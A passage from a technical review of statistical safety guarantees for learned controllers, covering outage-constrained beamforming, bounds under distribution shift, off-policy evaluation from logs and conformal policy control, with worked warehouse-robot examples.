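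Earlier work on beamforming often used a quantile penalty. For a 10% outage limit, this penalty uses the 90th percentile of the shortfall $\gamma - \mathrm{SINR}$, where $\gamma$ is the target SINR. The percentile is positive when more than 10% of cases are outages. Its gradient depends only on the cases next to the percentile, however large the batch is, so the gradient varies a lot from batch to batch.

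Schynol and Pesavento instead count every case, using a smooth approximation of the step from failure to success. With $x = \mathrm{SINR}/\gamma - 1$, a user counts as served to the degree

$$u_\beta(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta x}}.$$

A higher $\beta$ makes the step sharper, and training adjusts $\beta$ to the current level of violation. If the 10th percentile of $x$ is −0.5, meaning that a tenth of cases fall short by half or more, $\beta$ moves towards 1/0.5 = 2. If the percentile is −0.05, $\beta$ moves towards 20, and once the limit is met, it moves towards its maximum of 50.

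With this rule, a user at the 10th percentile counts as about 27% served, and that figure still rises noticeably if reception improves. If $\beta$ were 50 from the start, a user who gets half the target ratio would count as about $10^{-11}$ served and would contribute almost nothing to training. A $\beta$ of 50 is useful at the end of training because even a user only 10% below the target then counts as less than 1% served. When $\beta$ rose only to 10, the approximation stayed too smooth, and outage rates ended up 1.7 percentage points below the limit on average, which wastes power.

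Schynol and Pesavento divide the training data into four groups by measurement quality, each with its own outage limit and multiplier. With a single limit over all the data, the network could save power by failing more often on cases with poor measurements, which take the most power to serve, and less often on the others.

### Results with three users

The main baseline uses the same kind of search but treats the measurements as exact and adds a safety margin to every target ratio. Schynol and Pesavento tuned this margin until 10% of cases were outages. The table gives averages over five repeats, with power in units of the noise power:

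| Method | Poorest measurements: outages | Power | Best measurements: outages | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact channel known | 0% | 6.6 | 0% | 6.7 |
| Tuned safety margin | 10.0% | 15.4 | 10.0% | 7.3 |
| Network, quantile penalty | 9.7% | 11.8 | 8.0% | 5.6 |
| Network, smooth approximation | 10.1% | 11.0 | 9.4% | 5.1 |

With the poorest measurements, the network used 28% less power than the baseline at nearly the same outage rate. The baseline gives every user the same margin, including those who hardly need one, while the network can adjust the margin to each user and to how similar the users' channels are. A version of the network that couldn't compare users needed a power of 12.1 and had an outage rate of 10.6%.

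With the best measurements, the network used even less power than the algorithm that was given the exact channels. That algorithm serves every user every time, whereas the network can leave users unserved when reaching them would take the most power. This is a sensible use of an outage limit, but it matters which users are affected. In the simulation, every user gets a new random direction each time, so the outages are spread evenly. A real phone on a desk next to another one could be among the users who need the most power all day.

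The smooth approximation did slightly better than the quantile penalty, although part of the quantile version's extra power went toward achieving a lower outage rate. The smooth approximation also trained faster, in about 26,000 steps instead of 34,000.

The network also did well with compressed reports. In a test with 64 antennas and two users, each report contained only the four strongest components of the channel, with rounded strengths and delays. The best version used a power of 3.95, compared with 6.55 for the tuned margin, and had 9.9% outages. With one user, it had only 4.3% outages, so it left much of its outage allowance unused.

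These results do not show that a given trained network meets the limit. The outage rate of 10.1% has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points between repeats, so some of the five networks were probably above 10%. Schynol and Pesavento also removed channels for which the targets were impossible to meet even with exact knowledge of the channel. A real station would encounter such channels, and they would add to its outages.

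Training also requires the true channel, because the loss function uses it to calculate whether each user reached the target. A simulator can supply it, but a real network has only measurements. An operator could perhaps collect training data with unusually strong pilots. Schynol and Pesavento suggest reinforcement learning to avoid this problem, presumably because each user's phone could report whether it reached the target.

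### More users than in training

The network applies the same weights to every user, so it can run with any number of them. To test whether it still meets the limit, Schynol and Pesavento trained some models on one to four users and others on only two or three. The transmitter had eight chains in this test. The table gives the outage rates:

| Users | Poor measurements, trained on 1–4 | Poor measurements, trained on 2–3 | Good measurements, trained on 1–4 | Good measurements, trained on 2–3 |
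|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% | 9.7% | 6.7% | 7.3% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 9.5% | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 9.8% | 10.8% | 8.7% | 9.3% |
| 4 | 12.0% | 15.9% | 9.0% | 9.9% |

With good measurements, the models trained on two or three users did about as well as the others, even with four users. With poor measurements and four users, their outage rate was 15.9%, well over the limit. They failed more often than the models trained on one to four users despite using slightly more power (17.4 against 16.2). A fourth user adds another beam that leaks onto the other three, so the network has to allow for more interference than it did in training. This problem probably doesn't show up with good measurements because there is little leakage.

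Schynol and Pesavento describe the network's ability to generalise as excellent, which seems fair for good measurements but generous for poor ones. The weaker results with poor measurements are not apparent from the average outage rate. These models averaged 9.5% over the four conditions in the table with two or three users, which is within the limit, and only 10.1% over all eight conditions. Whether a limit is met on average depends on the mix of conditions, as with any marginal guarantee.

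Separate limits for each group reduce this problem only for the groups that the designers include. They also don't guarantee that training will succeed. The models trained on one to four users had a separate limit for four users with poor measurements but still had a 12.0% outage rate in that condition. The tuned safety margin reached 10.0% there, but it required a power of 29.8.

### Assumed and measured errors

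A station can also estimate the outage probability separately for each measurement if it knows how the errors are distributed. Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) do this in *A Data and Model-Driven Deep Learning Approach to Robust Downlink Beamforming Optimization*. They fix the total power and maximise the data rate that the worst-served user gets in at least 95% of cases. For each measured channel, they generate 1,000 possible true channels by adding random errors, then calculate the lowest user rate in each. They train the neural network to raise the 5th percentile of these rates.

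In a simulation with four antennas, four users and a power of 1 watt, the network achieved about 10.9 megabits per second, 14% more than an established optimisation method. To minimise power instead, the station tries different power levels until the percentile matches the required rate. This check applies to the current measurement, so an average over other channels can't hide a failure. However, it assumes Gaussian measurement errors with a known variance. Schynol and Pesavento's network doesn't need this assumption because it learns from pairs of measured and true channels.

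Wrongly assuming Gaussian measurement errors can push outages well above the limit. Goel and Chepuri (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Multiuser Beamforming*, simulated a station with three users where pilots from elsewhere occasionally contaminated the measurements. A transmission counted as an outage if at least one user missed the target. A design based on purely Gaussian errors was supposed to keep outages to 1% of transmissions, but its outage rate was about 10% when 4% of the measurements were contaminated. At that level, 11.5% of transmissions include at least one contaminated measurement ($1 - 0.96^3$), so nearly all of those must have failed.

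The paper's own method adds a common safety margin to the target ratios and calibrates it on 3,000 pairs of measured and true channels. It picks the smallest margin for which at most 29 of the 3,000 transmissions fail, both at that margin and at every larger one tested. In the same test, 0.98% of transmissions were outages, and the method used about twice the power of the Gaussian design. The method also works for beams from a neural network, provided the network stays fixed after calibration.

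The station doesn't transmit if the beams would exceed its power budget, and Goel and Chepuri don't count this as an outage. With their method, the station still transmitted in 99.98% of cases. With another method, which protected against every channel in a conformal prediction set, it had no outages but transmitted in only 0.19% of cases.

The guarantee requires the calibration data and later transmissions to be exchangeable, and Goel and Chepuri recalibrated the margin for each contamination level they tested. Without contamination, their method used slightly less power than the Gaussian design. If it were calibrated on uncontaminated data and contamination started later, its outage rate would probably rise to about 10% as well.

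## How much distribution shift can a tested percentile absorb?

Goel and Chepuri recalibrated their safety margin for each contamination level, which requires data from the new conditions. Engineers approving a controller before deployment usually lack such data. They can instead assume a limit on how much the conditions will change, called the shift radius $\alpha$, and make the test strict enough to cover any change within that limit. The distributions within the shift radius form the ambiguity set.

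Vincent and colleagues measure the shift in the cost of a run. Let $F_{\text{test}}(x)$ and $F_{\text{dep}}(x)$ be the shares of runs with a cost of at most $x$ in testing and in deployment. They assume that

$$\sup_x \big( F_{\text{test}}(x) - F_{\text{dep}}(x) \big) \le \alpha.$$

The left side is the one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. With $\alpha = 0.03$, the share of runs above any given cost is at most three percentage points higher in deployment than in testing. The distance is one-sided because lower costs in deployment do no harm.

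To cover such a shift, engineers bound the percentile $\tau + \alpha$ of the test costs instead of the percentile $\tau$. At least a fraction $\tau + \alpha$ of test runs have a cost of at most $q_{\tau+\alpha}$, so at least a fraction $\tau$ of deployed runs do too.

For an outage limit $\varepsilon$, this means testing against a limit of $\varepsilon - \alpha$. The number of runs without a failure then has to be at least $\ln\delta / \ln(1 - \varepsilon + \alpha)$. For a 5% limit at 95% confidence, the formula gives:

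| Shift radius | Percentile to test | Lowest confidence after 59 clean runs | Clean runs needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95th | 95% | 59 |
| 0.01 | 96th | 91% | 74 |
| 0.02 | 97th | 83% | 99 |
| 0.03 | 98th | 70% | 149 |
| 0.04 | 99th | 45% | 299 |
| 0.05 | 100th | 0% | No number is enough |

At a radius of 0.05, the test would have to prove that the controller never fails, which no finite number of runs can do.

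Good controllers also fail the stricter test more often. A robot with a 1% failure rate has a 22% chance of getting through 149 runs without a failure, compared with 55% for 59 runs. To give this robot a 90% chance of passing with $\alpha = 0.03$, the engineers would need nearly 1,300 runs and would have to allow up to 17 failures, whereas about 150 runs are enough without a shift.

If engineers ignore the shift, a longer test loses confidence faster. At a radius of 0.01, the confidence of a 1,000-run test of the 5% limit can fall from 95% to about 59%, compared with 91% for the 59-run test. At 0.03, the 1,000-run test's confidence can fall to practically zero. A short test usually gives a bound well above the 95th percentile of the test costs, which leaves some room for a shift, while a long test gives a bound close to that percentile, which can be too low after a shift. Vincent and colleagues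 recommend a precise bound on a higher percentile rather than a loose bound, so that the allowance matches the expected shift.

The CVaR is more fragile. A shift of radius $\alpha$ can move a fraction $\alpha$ of all runs to the worst possible cost, so the robust bound must count that fraction at that cost. With 1,000 runs, the bound on the average cost of the worst 5% of runs already puts 77% of its weight on the worst possible cost, and a radius of only 0.01 raises this to 97%. Even with unlimited runs, the weight at that radius would be 20%.

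### Tests with a known shift

Vincent and colleagues checked these formulas on simulated robots by changing how widely the starting positions vary. For a running robot, they computed percentile bounds at one noise level and compared them with the true percentile at others. The bounds held at least as often as the formula predicted. When they reduced the noise, the bounds held more often, although the formula predicted a loss of confidence. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance counts a rise in costs at any level, including levels that do not affect the percentile being bounded.

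For a walking robot, they computed bounds on the failure probability with allowances of 0, 5, 10 and 15 percentage points. Each bound held at its stated confidence level whenever the failure rate rose by no more than the allowance. They measured the actual rise by simulating 10,000 runs under the changed conditions. The experiments therefore support the formulas, but an engineer with an untried robot still has to choose the allowance $\alpha$ without such a measurement.

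Choosing $\alpha$ is close to assuming the answer. The engineer wants to know the failure rate after the shift, and in a pass-or-fail test, choosing $\alpha$ means assuming that this rate will rise by at most $\alpha$. When oil became four times as common in the warehouse, the failure rate rose by 5.85 percentage points. To predict that increase, the engineer would have needed to know about the oil and how often this robot slides on it.

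### Measuring the shift in the conditions

Another approach is to limit how much the conditions change, which does not require knowing how the controller responds. If $P$ is the distribution of conditions in deployment and $P_0$ the one in testing, an f-divergence measures the change as

$$D_f(P, P_0) = \int f\!\left(\frac{dP}{dP_0}\right) dP_0,$$

where $dP/dP_0$ is the factor by which each condition has become more common, and $f$ is a convex function with $f(1) = 0$. With $f(z) = \tfrac12|z-1|$, this is the total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any event. If oily floors increase from 5% to 20% of trips and nothing else changes, the distance is 0.15 for every robot.

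Under the data-processing inequality, the distribution of anything computed from a run, such as its cost, can't shift by more than the distribution of runs. A limit on the shift in conditions therefore applies to failures too, provided the robot responds to each condition as it did in the test.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, apply f-divergences to programs that monitor a machine while it runs. The program predicts the rest of the run and estimates by how much the machine will meet its requirement. Conformal prediction provides a safety margin based on past prediction errors. To cover a shift, they take the margin from a higher percentile of those errors. For total variation, they add the radius to the percentile, as in the Kolmogorov-Smirnov case. For other f-divergences, they find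 the percentile by solving small convex optimisation problems.

A simulated F-16 fighter had to stay at least 60 feet above the ground. Its random height errors had a standard deviation of 3 feet in the calibration runs and 3.5 feet in the test runs. Zhao and colleagues wanted the predicted lower bound to hold in 80% of runs, and allowing for a total variation distance of 0.142 raised the percentile from 80 to 94.2. Over 50 repeats with 2,000 calibration runs each, the margin with this allowance reached the 80% target, and the margin without it fell short. With a target of 90%, the same allowance would have given an infinite margin, because 0.142 is more than the permitted miss rate of 0.10.

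The 0.142 is the shift in the prediction errors. The shift in whole runs is much larger because small changes at each time step accumulate. If each run has 106 independent height errors, the total variation distance between runs is at least 0.46 by a standard inequality, which would rule out a finite margin even at 80%. Measuring the shift in the prediction errors avoids this problem but requires runs from the deployed system.

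Other f-divergences are less severe on rare failures. For $f(z) = (z-1)^2$, which gives the chi-squared divergence, the optimisation problem has an explicit solution. A failure probability of $p$ in testing can rise in deployment to at most

$$p + \sqrt{\alpha\, p\,(1-p)}.$$

The chi-squared radius is the variance, over test conditions, of the factor by which each condition has become more common. The increase in oil corresponds to a radius of 0.47. To keep its failure rate within 5% after any shift of that size, a robot may fail in at most 0.44% of test runs, which 679 runs without a failure would demonstrate. A total variation radius of 0.15 describes the same increase in oil, but no number of runs is enough for it, because it allows an event's probability to rise from zero to 15%. Under the chi-squared radius, the probability of a very rare event can rise only slightly.

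This advantage requires that testing included every condition that can occur in deployment. If some trips involve an obstacle that never appeared in testing, the chi-squared divergence is infinite. A total variation bound can still account for the obstacle if it is rare enough.

Both measures exaggerate small changes that affect every run. Suppose the robot's camera ages and all images become slightly brighter. If no new image exactly matches an old one, the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, even though the robot might drive exactly as before.

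### Small changes to every run

Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, handle this with two radii. Every case may change by up to a distance $r$, and a fraction $\alpha$ of cases may also change in any way at all. If these changes apply to the cost, the worst possible percentile in deployment is

$$q_{\tau+\alpha} + r,$$

where $q$ refers to the test costs. Setting $r = 0$ gives the total variation result.

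Suppose the robot gets stranded if it uses more than 2 units of battery charge on a trip. Engineers expect cold weather to raise every trip's use by up to 0.2 units, and a new shelf layout to affect up to 3% of trips in ways they can't predict. They then need to show that the 98th percentile in the test is at most 1.8 units, which takes 149 runs that all use 1.8 units or less. The layout change increases the number of runs needed, while the cold weather only lowers the threshold. The lower threshold would make little difference to a robot that normally uses 1 unit, but one that often uses 1.9 would fail the test.

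If $r$ measures changes in the inputs, such as the brightness of pixels, engineers also need a Lipschitz constant $k$, the most that the cost can change per unit of change in the input. The percentile then rises by $kr$. However, $k$ is hard to obtain for neural networks. In tests on image classifiers, Aolaritei and colleagues found that an estimated $k$ made the prediction sets too large, so they used $k = 2$, which was enough in practice.

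They added noise to handwritten digits and photographs and replaced up to 5% of the labels with wrong ones. As these changes grew, the coverage of ordinary prediction sets fell further below the intended 90%, while the robust sets stayed above it. They also tested the robust sets on photographs of animals from automatic cameras in new locations. With the best choice of the two radii, the sets reached 90% coverage and contained about seven of the 182 classes. But they found the suitable radii by checking coverage on the shifted photographs, which an operator couldn't do before deployment.

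### Wasserstein distance and yes-or-no failures

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average change that turns one distribution into another. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (Herceg and Antunes, 2026) applies it to the disturbances that push a system off course. The paper considers shifts within a radius $\alpha$, measured in the same units as the disturbances. If a controller's cost rises by at most $L$ per unit of disturbance, such a shift can raise its expected cost by at most $\alpha L$.

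The term "PAC-Bayesian" refers to a type of guarantee for randomised controllers. Training produces a probability distribution $Q$ over controllers, and the engineer draws one from it. With confidence $1-\delta$ over $n$ training runs, the expected cost in deployment, averaged over $Q$, is at most

$$\mathbb{E}_{K \sim Q}\big[\hat R(K) + \alpha L(K)\big] + \sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}_{K \sim Q}[\sigma(K)^2]\,\big(\mathrm{KL}(Q \Vert P) + \ln(n/\delta)\big)}{n-1}}.$$

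Here $\hat R(K)$ is controller $K$'s average cost in training, and $\sigma(K)$ bounds how widely its costs vary. The KL term measures how far $Q$ has moved from a distribution $P$ chosen before training. More data shrinks the square root but not the shift term $\alpha L(K)$, which training can reduce by favouring controllers less sensitive to disturbances. Earlier PAC-Bayesian work on control used f-divergences and gave every controller the same allowance for shift.

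For a linear system with known dynamics, $L$ is the largest factor by which the controlled system turns a disturbance into cost. Herceg and Antunes tested the bound on a simulated object with a position and a velocity over ten time steps. They set the radius $\alpha$ to 0.08, which allows for a large shift, since a typical disturbance over the whole run had a size of about 0.09. After they moved the mean of the disturbances, the bound without the shift term was too low at every training size. The robust bound, which includes that term, held, and the controllers trained with it also had lower costs. However, they chose a shift within the radius, so the experiment doesn't test whether 0.08 would cover a real shift.

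This result bounds the expected cost. Markov's inequality turns it into a bound on the outage probability, but usually a very loose one. Using failure as the cost doesn't help, because the result requires a finite $L$.

Suppose the robot drops any parcel heavier than 10 kg. If every parcel weighs 9.99 kg in testing and 10.01 kg in deployment, the Wasserstein distance is only 0.02 kg, but the failure rate rises from 0% to 100%. The failure indicator jumps from 0 to 1 at 10 kg, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant $L$.

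A graded cost avoids the jump. The engineers could set it to 0 for parcels up to 9 kg, let it rise evenly to 1 at 10 kg, and keep it at 1 for heavier parcels, which makes $L$ 1 per kilogram. The graded cost is never lower than the cost of failure, so the deployed failure rate is at most the average graded cost in testing plus $0.02$. If 2% of test parcels weigh more than 9 kg, that average is at most $0.02$, so at most 4% of deployed trips fail.

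A grading zone of width $m$ adds $\alpha/m$ to the bound. Widening the zone reduces this term but counts more safe runs as near-failures. The calculation is closely related to the two radii in the Lévy-Prokhorov approach, because if the average change is at most $\alpha$, then by Markov's inequality at most a fraction $\alpha/m$ of cases change by more than $m$. Both approaches require engineers to measure how close each run came to failing. This is easy when failure depends on a parcel's weight, but much harder when it depends on whether a neural network mistakes a person for a shadow.

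### Reweighting the test runs

Engineers sometimes have data from the deployment conditions before the robot starts work there, such as camera images from the new warehouse. They can then correct for the shift in those images by weighting each test run, as in importance sampling, by the probability density of its images in deployment divided by their density in testing. To estimate this ratio, they can train a classifier to distinguish test images from deployment images. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of both and gives an image an 80% probability of coming from deployment, the image's weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

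Suppose 90% of test runs were during the day and 10% at night, but half of deployed runs will be at night. The robot fails in 1% of daytime runs and 6% of night runs, so its failure rate is 1.5% in testing and will be 3.5% in deployment. Weighting each daytime test run by 0.56 and each night run by 5 gives an estimate of 3.5% on average. The weighted estimate is less precise because it depends mostly on the few night runs. 1,000 weighted test runs estimate this failure rate about as precisely as 220 deployed runs would.

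Weighted conformal prediction uses the same weights for prediction sets. It adds up the weights of the calibration errors instead of counting the errors up to a chosen rank. Aolaritei and colleagues note that these methods depend on accurate density ratios, which can be difficult to estimate. As in importance sampling, the test must include every condition that occurs in deployment.

Reweighting fails if an unobserved cause of failure has shifted. In the oil example, the classifier finds no difference between the images from before and after the leak, so every weight is 1 and the estimated failure rate stays at 2.95%, although the true rate is now 8.8%. Collecting more images doesn't help, because the method assumes that runs with the same image have the same failure probability as before, and the oil has changed that probability.

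The weights would be right if the engineers had recorded the floor's condition in each test run and knew how common oil had become. Oily runs would get a weight of 4 and dry runs 0.84, and the estimate would be 8.8%. The robot would not need to detect the oil.

A large enough radius on the costs covers hidden causes of shift even if engineers haven't identified them. Engineers could therefore reweight the runs for shifts they can measure, such as lighting, and add a radius for everything else.

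### Controllers with partial measurements

The percentile test also covers controllers that see only part of the state, so Vincent and colleagues' bound under distribution shift limits outages for these controllers too. Zhao and colleagues guarantee a probability of meeting the requirement, but their monitoring program requires observations of the full state up to the current time.

Herceg and Antunes also assume that the controller observes every past state. Their approach would probably extend to noisy measurements. If the system is linear and the controller's actions are linear in the measurements, the whole run is still a linear function of the disturbances and the sensor noise, so the engineer could treat the noise as part of the disturbance and calculate $L$ as before. The bound would still limit only the expected cost.

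The same restriction applies to linear-quadratic-Gaussian control, the best-known problem of this kind, in which a controller receives noisy measurements of a linear system and minimises an expected quadratic cost. In distributionally robust versions, the controller minimises the worst expected cost over an ambiguity set of noise distributions.

Suppose the robot's prediction of its position and its sensor reading have independent errors, each with a variance of 1 m². The best estimate gives them equal weight and has an expected squared error of 0.5 m². If the ambiguity set allows the sensor's variance to reach 2 m², the robust estimate gives the sensor a weight of one third. Its worst-case expected squared error is 0.67 m², compared with 0.75 m² for equal weights.

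Suppose the robot hits a shelf whenever the error exceeds 3 m. From the expected squared error alone, the engineer can guarantee only that this happens in at most $0.67/9$, or 7.4%, of cases, which doesn't meet a 5% limit. The probability would be about 0.02% if the errors were Gaussian, but the engineer can't rely on that figure because the ambiguity set may contain other distributions. To guarantee the 5% limit, the engineer would have to build it into the optimisation or test the finished controller.

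### Where the radius comes from

The main objection to all these guarantees is that the engineer usually has to assume the radius. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that choosing it may be difficult. Zhao and colleagues describe it as a parameter for making the method more robust, as is common in robust control. Aolaritei and colleagues leave automatic estimation of their two radii to future work. If the real shift is larger than the radius, the outage limit may not hold, and the test data would not show this.

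The most direct way to estimate the radius is to compare test runs with deployed runs. For their experiments, Zhao and colleagues computed prediction errors under both sets of conditions and fitted a smooth density curve to each set of errors. Half the area between the two curves estimates the total variation distance. They did this for three kinds of error and used the largest estimate. They stated no confidence level for it and used it only to validate their method.

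If an engineer has enough deployed runs to estimate the radius, it is usually better to test the controller on them. With 59 runs, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality determines the cost distribution only to within 0.16 at 95% confidence, which is too imprecise for a 5% limit. Reducing the error to 0.02 would take about 3,700 runs. But if none of the 59 runs fails, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence, without assuming a radius, that the controller meets the limit in deployment.

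Estimating a radius makes more sense if it can be reused. A company could compare failure rates in testing and deployment at warehouses where its robots already work. If the failure rate rose by at most three percentage points at each of 59 randomly chosen warehouses, the company could claim with 95% confidence that the rise is no larger at at least 95% of all such warehouses. The company would need many runs at each warehouse to measure the rise, and the claim would apply to a new warehouse only if it resembled the earlier ones.

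Measuring conditions often takes less work than doing complete runs. Engineers could survey lighting, floor friction and parcel weights at a new site and calculate the distance from the test conditions. The estimate would leave out anything they didn't measure, such as the oil. Aolaritei and colleagues mention two earlier procedures for f-divergences, one based on an assumed collection of possible shifts and the other on an optimisation problem. They consider both computationally complex and dependent on restrictive assumptions.

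An engineer who can't estimate the radius can still report how large a shift the test result would tolerate, which is the outage limit minus the upper bound on the failure rate in testing. After 299 runs without a failure, the bound is 1%, so the failure rate can rise by four percentage points before it exceeds a 5% limit. After 1,000 such runs, it can rise by 4.7 points. Further testing can add at most 0.3 points, because the tolerance can't exceed the limit. Someone who knows the new site then has to judge whether a larger rise is plausible.

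## What if a new controller changes the conditions it meets?

The oil in the warehouse would have been there whichever controller the robot used, but a new controller can also cause a shift itself. If engineers give the robot a faster controller, it will reach corners at speeds that are rare in the old logs, and people who used to walk past it may start to jump aside. Data from the old controller then don't represent the conditions the new one meets, even if nothing else in the warehouse has changed.

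*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) simulates a car that has to get past a pedestrian. The pedestrian walks in a straight line at a speed of 0.5 and also moves away from the car, at a speed of 0.1 if the car is 3 units away and 0.5 if it is 1 unit away. When a cautious car keeps its distance, pedestrians stay close to their straight paths, so a planner that learns from these runs will set a small safety margin. The car then passes closer, and pedestrians leave the paths that the planner predicted.

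Fresh test runs of the new controller would include the ways its surroundings react to it, so bounds computed from those runs remain valid. But testing puts people at risk, because a bad controller has to fail at least once before the test rejects it. Engineers would therefore like to estimate the failure rate before the first run, or at least limit how much the new controller can change.

### Estimating percentiles from old logs

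Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, estimate the whole distribution of a new controller's results from runs of an old one. They reweight the runs as in importance sampling, but the weights compare two controllers instead of two sets of conditions. A run with observations $o_t$ and actions $a_t$ gets the weight

$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid o_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid o_t)}.$$

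The probabilities with which the world produces states and observations are the same for both controllers, so they cancel. The paper works with rewards. For costs, the estimated share of the new controller's runs that cost at most $x$ is

$$\hat F(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\mathbf{1}\{J_i \le x\},$$

and the estimated 95th percentile is the lowest cost at which $\hat F$ reaches 95%.

Suppose the warehouse robot decides once per trip whether to take a blind corner fast or slowly. It fails in 6% of fast trips and 1% of slow ones. The old controller goes fast 20% of the time, so it fails in 2% of trips. The new one goes fast 60% of the time. Each fast trip in the log gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and each slow trip a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Failed fast trips make up 1.2% of the log and failed slow trips 0.8%, so the weighted failure rate is $3 \times 1.2\% + 0.5 \times 0.8\% = 4\%$,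 which is the new controller's true rate.

The weights average 1 only in the long run, so $\hat F$ can end above or below 100% in a finite log. If it ends below 95%, the formula gives no 95th percentile. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of $n$ fixes this and usually makes the estimate steadier, but adds a small bias.

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality also doesn't apply, because the weights are uneven. Chandak and colleagues instead choose several cost levels and, for each, compute a confidence interval for the true share of runs that cost no more than that level. They divide the permitted error $\delta$ among the intervals. Because a cumulative distribution never decreases, the intervals also bound it between the chosen levels. The upper bound on the 95th percentile is the lowest chosen cost at which the lower end of the interval reaches 95%. If no chosen cost qualifies,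 the bound is the worst possible cost, which the engineer must know. The same intervals give bounds for other percentiles, and all the bounds hold at the same time.

The method needs the probability with which the old controller chose each logged action. It also needs overlap, meaning the old controller must have had a reasonable chance of taking any action the new one might take in the same situation. This is a serious restriction for robots because many controllers always take the same action in a given situation, and their logs contain nothing about the alternatives. To use the method, engineers would have to add some randomness to the old controller while it was still in service.

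Partial observation causes little trouble because the weights are computed without the hidden state, and the log includes failures caused by undetected oil in their usual proportion. The two controllers may use different sensors, provided the log contains the probabilities that the old one used. If those are missing and engineers reconstruct them from the new robot's sensors, the weights can be wrong.

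Reactions within a run are covered too, because pedestrians respond to a given action in the same way under both controllers. But people who learn over several weeks that the robot no longer gives way may respond differently to the same action, and the old log can't include those responses. For gradual drift, Chandak and colleagues fit a trend to past results and extrapolate it. In a simulated recommendation system whose users' interests changed quickly, the bounds that ignored the drift were badly wrong and the extrapolated ones were more accurate. The extrapolation assumes the trend continues, which seems doubtful just after a new controller is deployed.

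The biggest obstacle is the length of a run. Suppose the old controller chooses between two speeds with equal probability at every step, and the new one chooses them with probabilities of 60% and 40%. The average squared ratio per step is

$$0.5 \times 1.2^2 + 0.5 \times 0.8^2 = 1.04.$$

Over $T$ steps, the average squared weight is $1.04^T$. If failures are unrelated to the weights, 1,000 logged runs then contain about as much information on the new failure rate as this many runs of the new controller:

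| Steps at which the controllers differ | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent number of new runs | 676 | 141 | 20 | 0.4 |

For the robot that chooses a speed 100 times on each trip, the log is nearly useless even though the two controllers are quite similar. If they differ at only ten steps, at corners, the log is still useful. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge the exponential growth and say it may be unavoidable in problems where the latest observation doesn't contain everything relevant.

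They tested the method on a diabetes treatment simulator, the recommendation system and a small navigation task with partial observation. With about 95,000 samples, it estimated the distributions accurately. Bounds on tail measures such as CVaR needed more data to tighten than bounds on the median. Resampling the logged runs gave much tighter bounds, but those bounds aren't guaranteed to hold with the stated confidence.

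### Capping the new controller's probabilities

If engineers use the logs to estimate the failure rates of many candidates and deploy the boldest one that looks safe, they will tend to favour candidates whose failure rates the logs understate by chance. The same problem arises when they test several controllers and pick the one with the best results. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by making the choice part of the calibration.

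They start from a policy that is known to meet the limit and a new policy trained for higher reward. The deployed policy lies between them:

$$\pi_\beta(a \mid x) \propto \min\big(\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid x),\; \beta\,\pi_{\text{safe}}(a \mid x)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the situation, $a$ the action and $\beta$ the cap. The symbol $\propto$ means that the results are rescaled to add up to one. With the old and new corner policies from above, the cap has this effect:

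| Cap $\beta$ | Trips taken fast | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 20% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 33% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 3.5% |
| 3 or more | 60% | 4.0% |

For a limit of 3%, the best cap is 4/3, and the robot then goes fast 40% of the time. It can do this without a new network by drawing actions from the new policy until it accepts one, always accepting "slow" and accepting "fast" 44% of the time.

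The engineer doesn't know the failure rates in the table, so has to choose $\beta$ from logged cases. For each cap, every logged case gets a weight $w_i$, the capped policy's probability of the logged action divided by the probability under the policy that produced it. If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the cap is acceptable when

$$\frac{\sum_{i\ \text{failed}} w_i + w_{\max}}{\sum_i w_i + w_{\max}} \le \varepsilon,$$

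where $w_{\max}$ is the largest weight the next case could have. The formula counts that unseen case as a failure. If all weights are 1, for example, 99 logged cases may contain at most four failures for a 5% limit. The search starts at the lowest cap, raises it gradually, and stops before the first cap that breaks the condition. It never skips over a bad cap to reach a bolder one that looks acceptable.

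The theorem limits the failure probability to

$$\varepsilon + \max(\varepsilon,\, 1-\varepsilon)\, s,$$

where $s$ measures how much the chosen cap changes, relative to its size, when one logged case replaces another. For a 5% limit and an average change of 1%, the guarantee is 5.95%. It is an average over possible logs as well as new cases, without a separate confidence level for the log that the engineer actually has. The theorem also uses exact weights, which require a sum over every ordering of the cases. Prinster and colleagues approximate them in practice, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the algorithm they ran.

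The theory also treats each case as one situation and one action, and requires that the policy not influence which situations arise. This restriction matters more for robots, because a robot's next image depends on its last action. Engineers would have to treat a whole run as a single action, and the run's weight would again be a product over all steps.

None of the experiments controlled a physical machine. In one, a program chose training data for three regression problems, with a 20% cap on the share of choices that violated a constraint. The cap kept violations at that level while the prediction error fell, in some cases below the error without a cap. In another, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial version of molecular design. Without a cap, more than 80% of its proposals soon became infeasible. Caps somewhat above 60% gave slightly better designs than no cap,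 probably because the model wasted fewer trials. This is encouraging for exploration, but a 60% cap is much higher than the 5% that a warehouse might require.

### Changing the controller in small steps

The car and pedestrian example needs a method that works over whole runs. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues let the car's plan change a little at a time and add an allowance for the pedestrian's reaction to each change. They begin with a safety margin $r_0$ that is certainly wide enough. In round $j$, the car drives with margin $r_j$, and the engineers record the largest distance in each run between the pedestrian's predicted and actual positions. Conformal prediction turns these distances into a bound $q_j$ valid for the current plan.

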